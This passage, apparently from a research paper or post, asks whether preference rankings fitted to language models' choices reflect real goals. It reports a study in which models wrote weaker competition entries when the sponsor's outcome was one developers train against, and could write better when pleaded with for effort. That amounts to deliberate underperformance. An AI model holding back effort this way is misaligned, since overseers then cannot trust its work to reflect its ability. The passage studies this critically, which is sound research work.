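A model's answers about which outcome is preferable may also fit a single ranking because they reflect what its training text treats as preferable. A single ranking also describes Gemma 3 12B's answers about which city is larger, but that does not mean Gemma wants cities to be large. A good fit shows that the model answers one question consistently, but does not show that its answers express a goal.

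If they did, the same utilities should affect what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to forced choices, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. For each task they compared an entry written for an outcome the model ranked high with one written for an outcome it ranked low.

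Judges who didn't know which entry was which preferred the first 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have written better, because entries written after a plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with entries from the ordinary prompt. The models wrote worse entries when the prompt named an outcome that most developers train models to avoid, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries from a prompt that named no outcome. So what the sponsor would fund affected the models' writing, but not in line with their own rankings.

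Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. This seems right for the forced-choice results, though we don't know what the model believes. A model that doubts the sponsor exists has no reason to try harder, whatever its preferences. People can also rank two charities without writing a better essay for the one they prefer.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model does the task it picks rather than just saying it would, so their scores are direct evidence about which work a model will take on when it has a choice. But forecasts based on a model's earlier choices can easily fail. When Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play an evil character, one paragraph of instructions was enough to make its earlier choices a misleading guide to its later ones.
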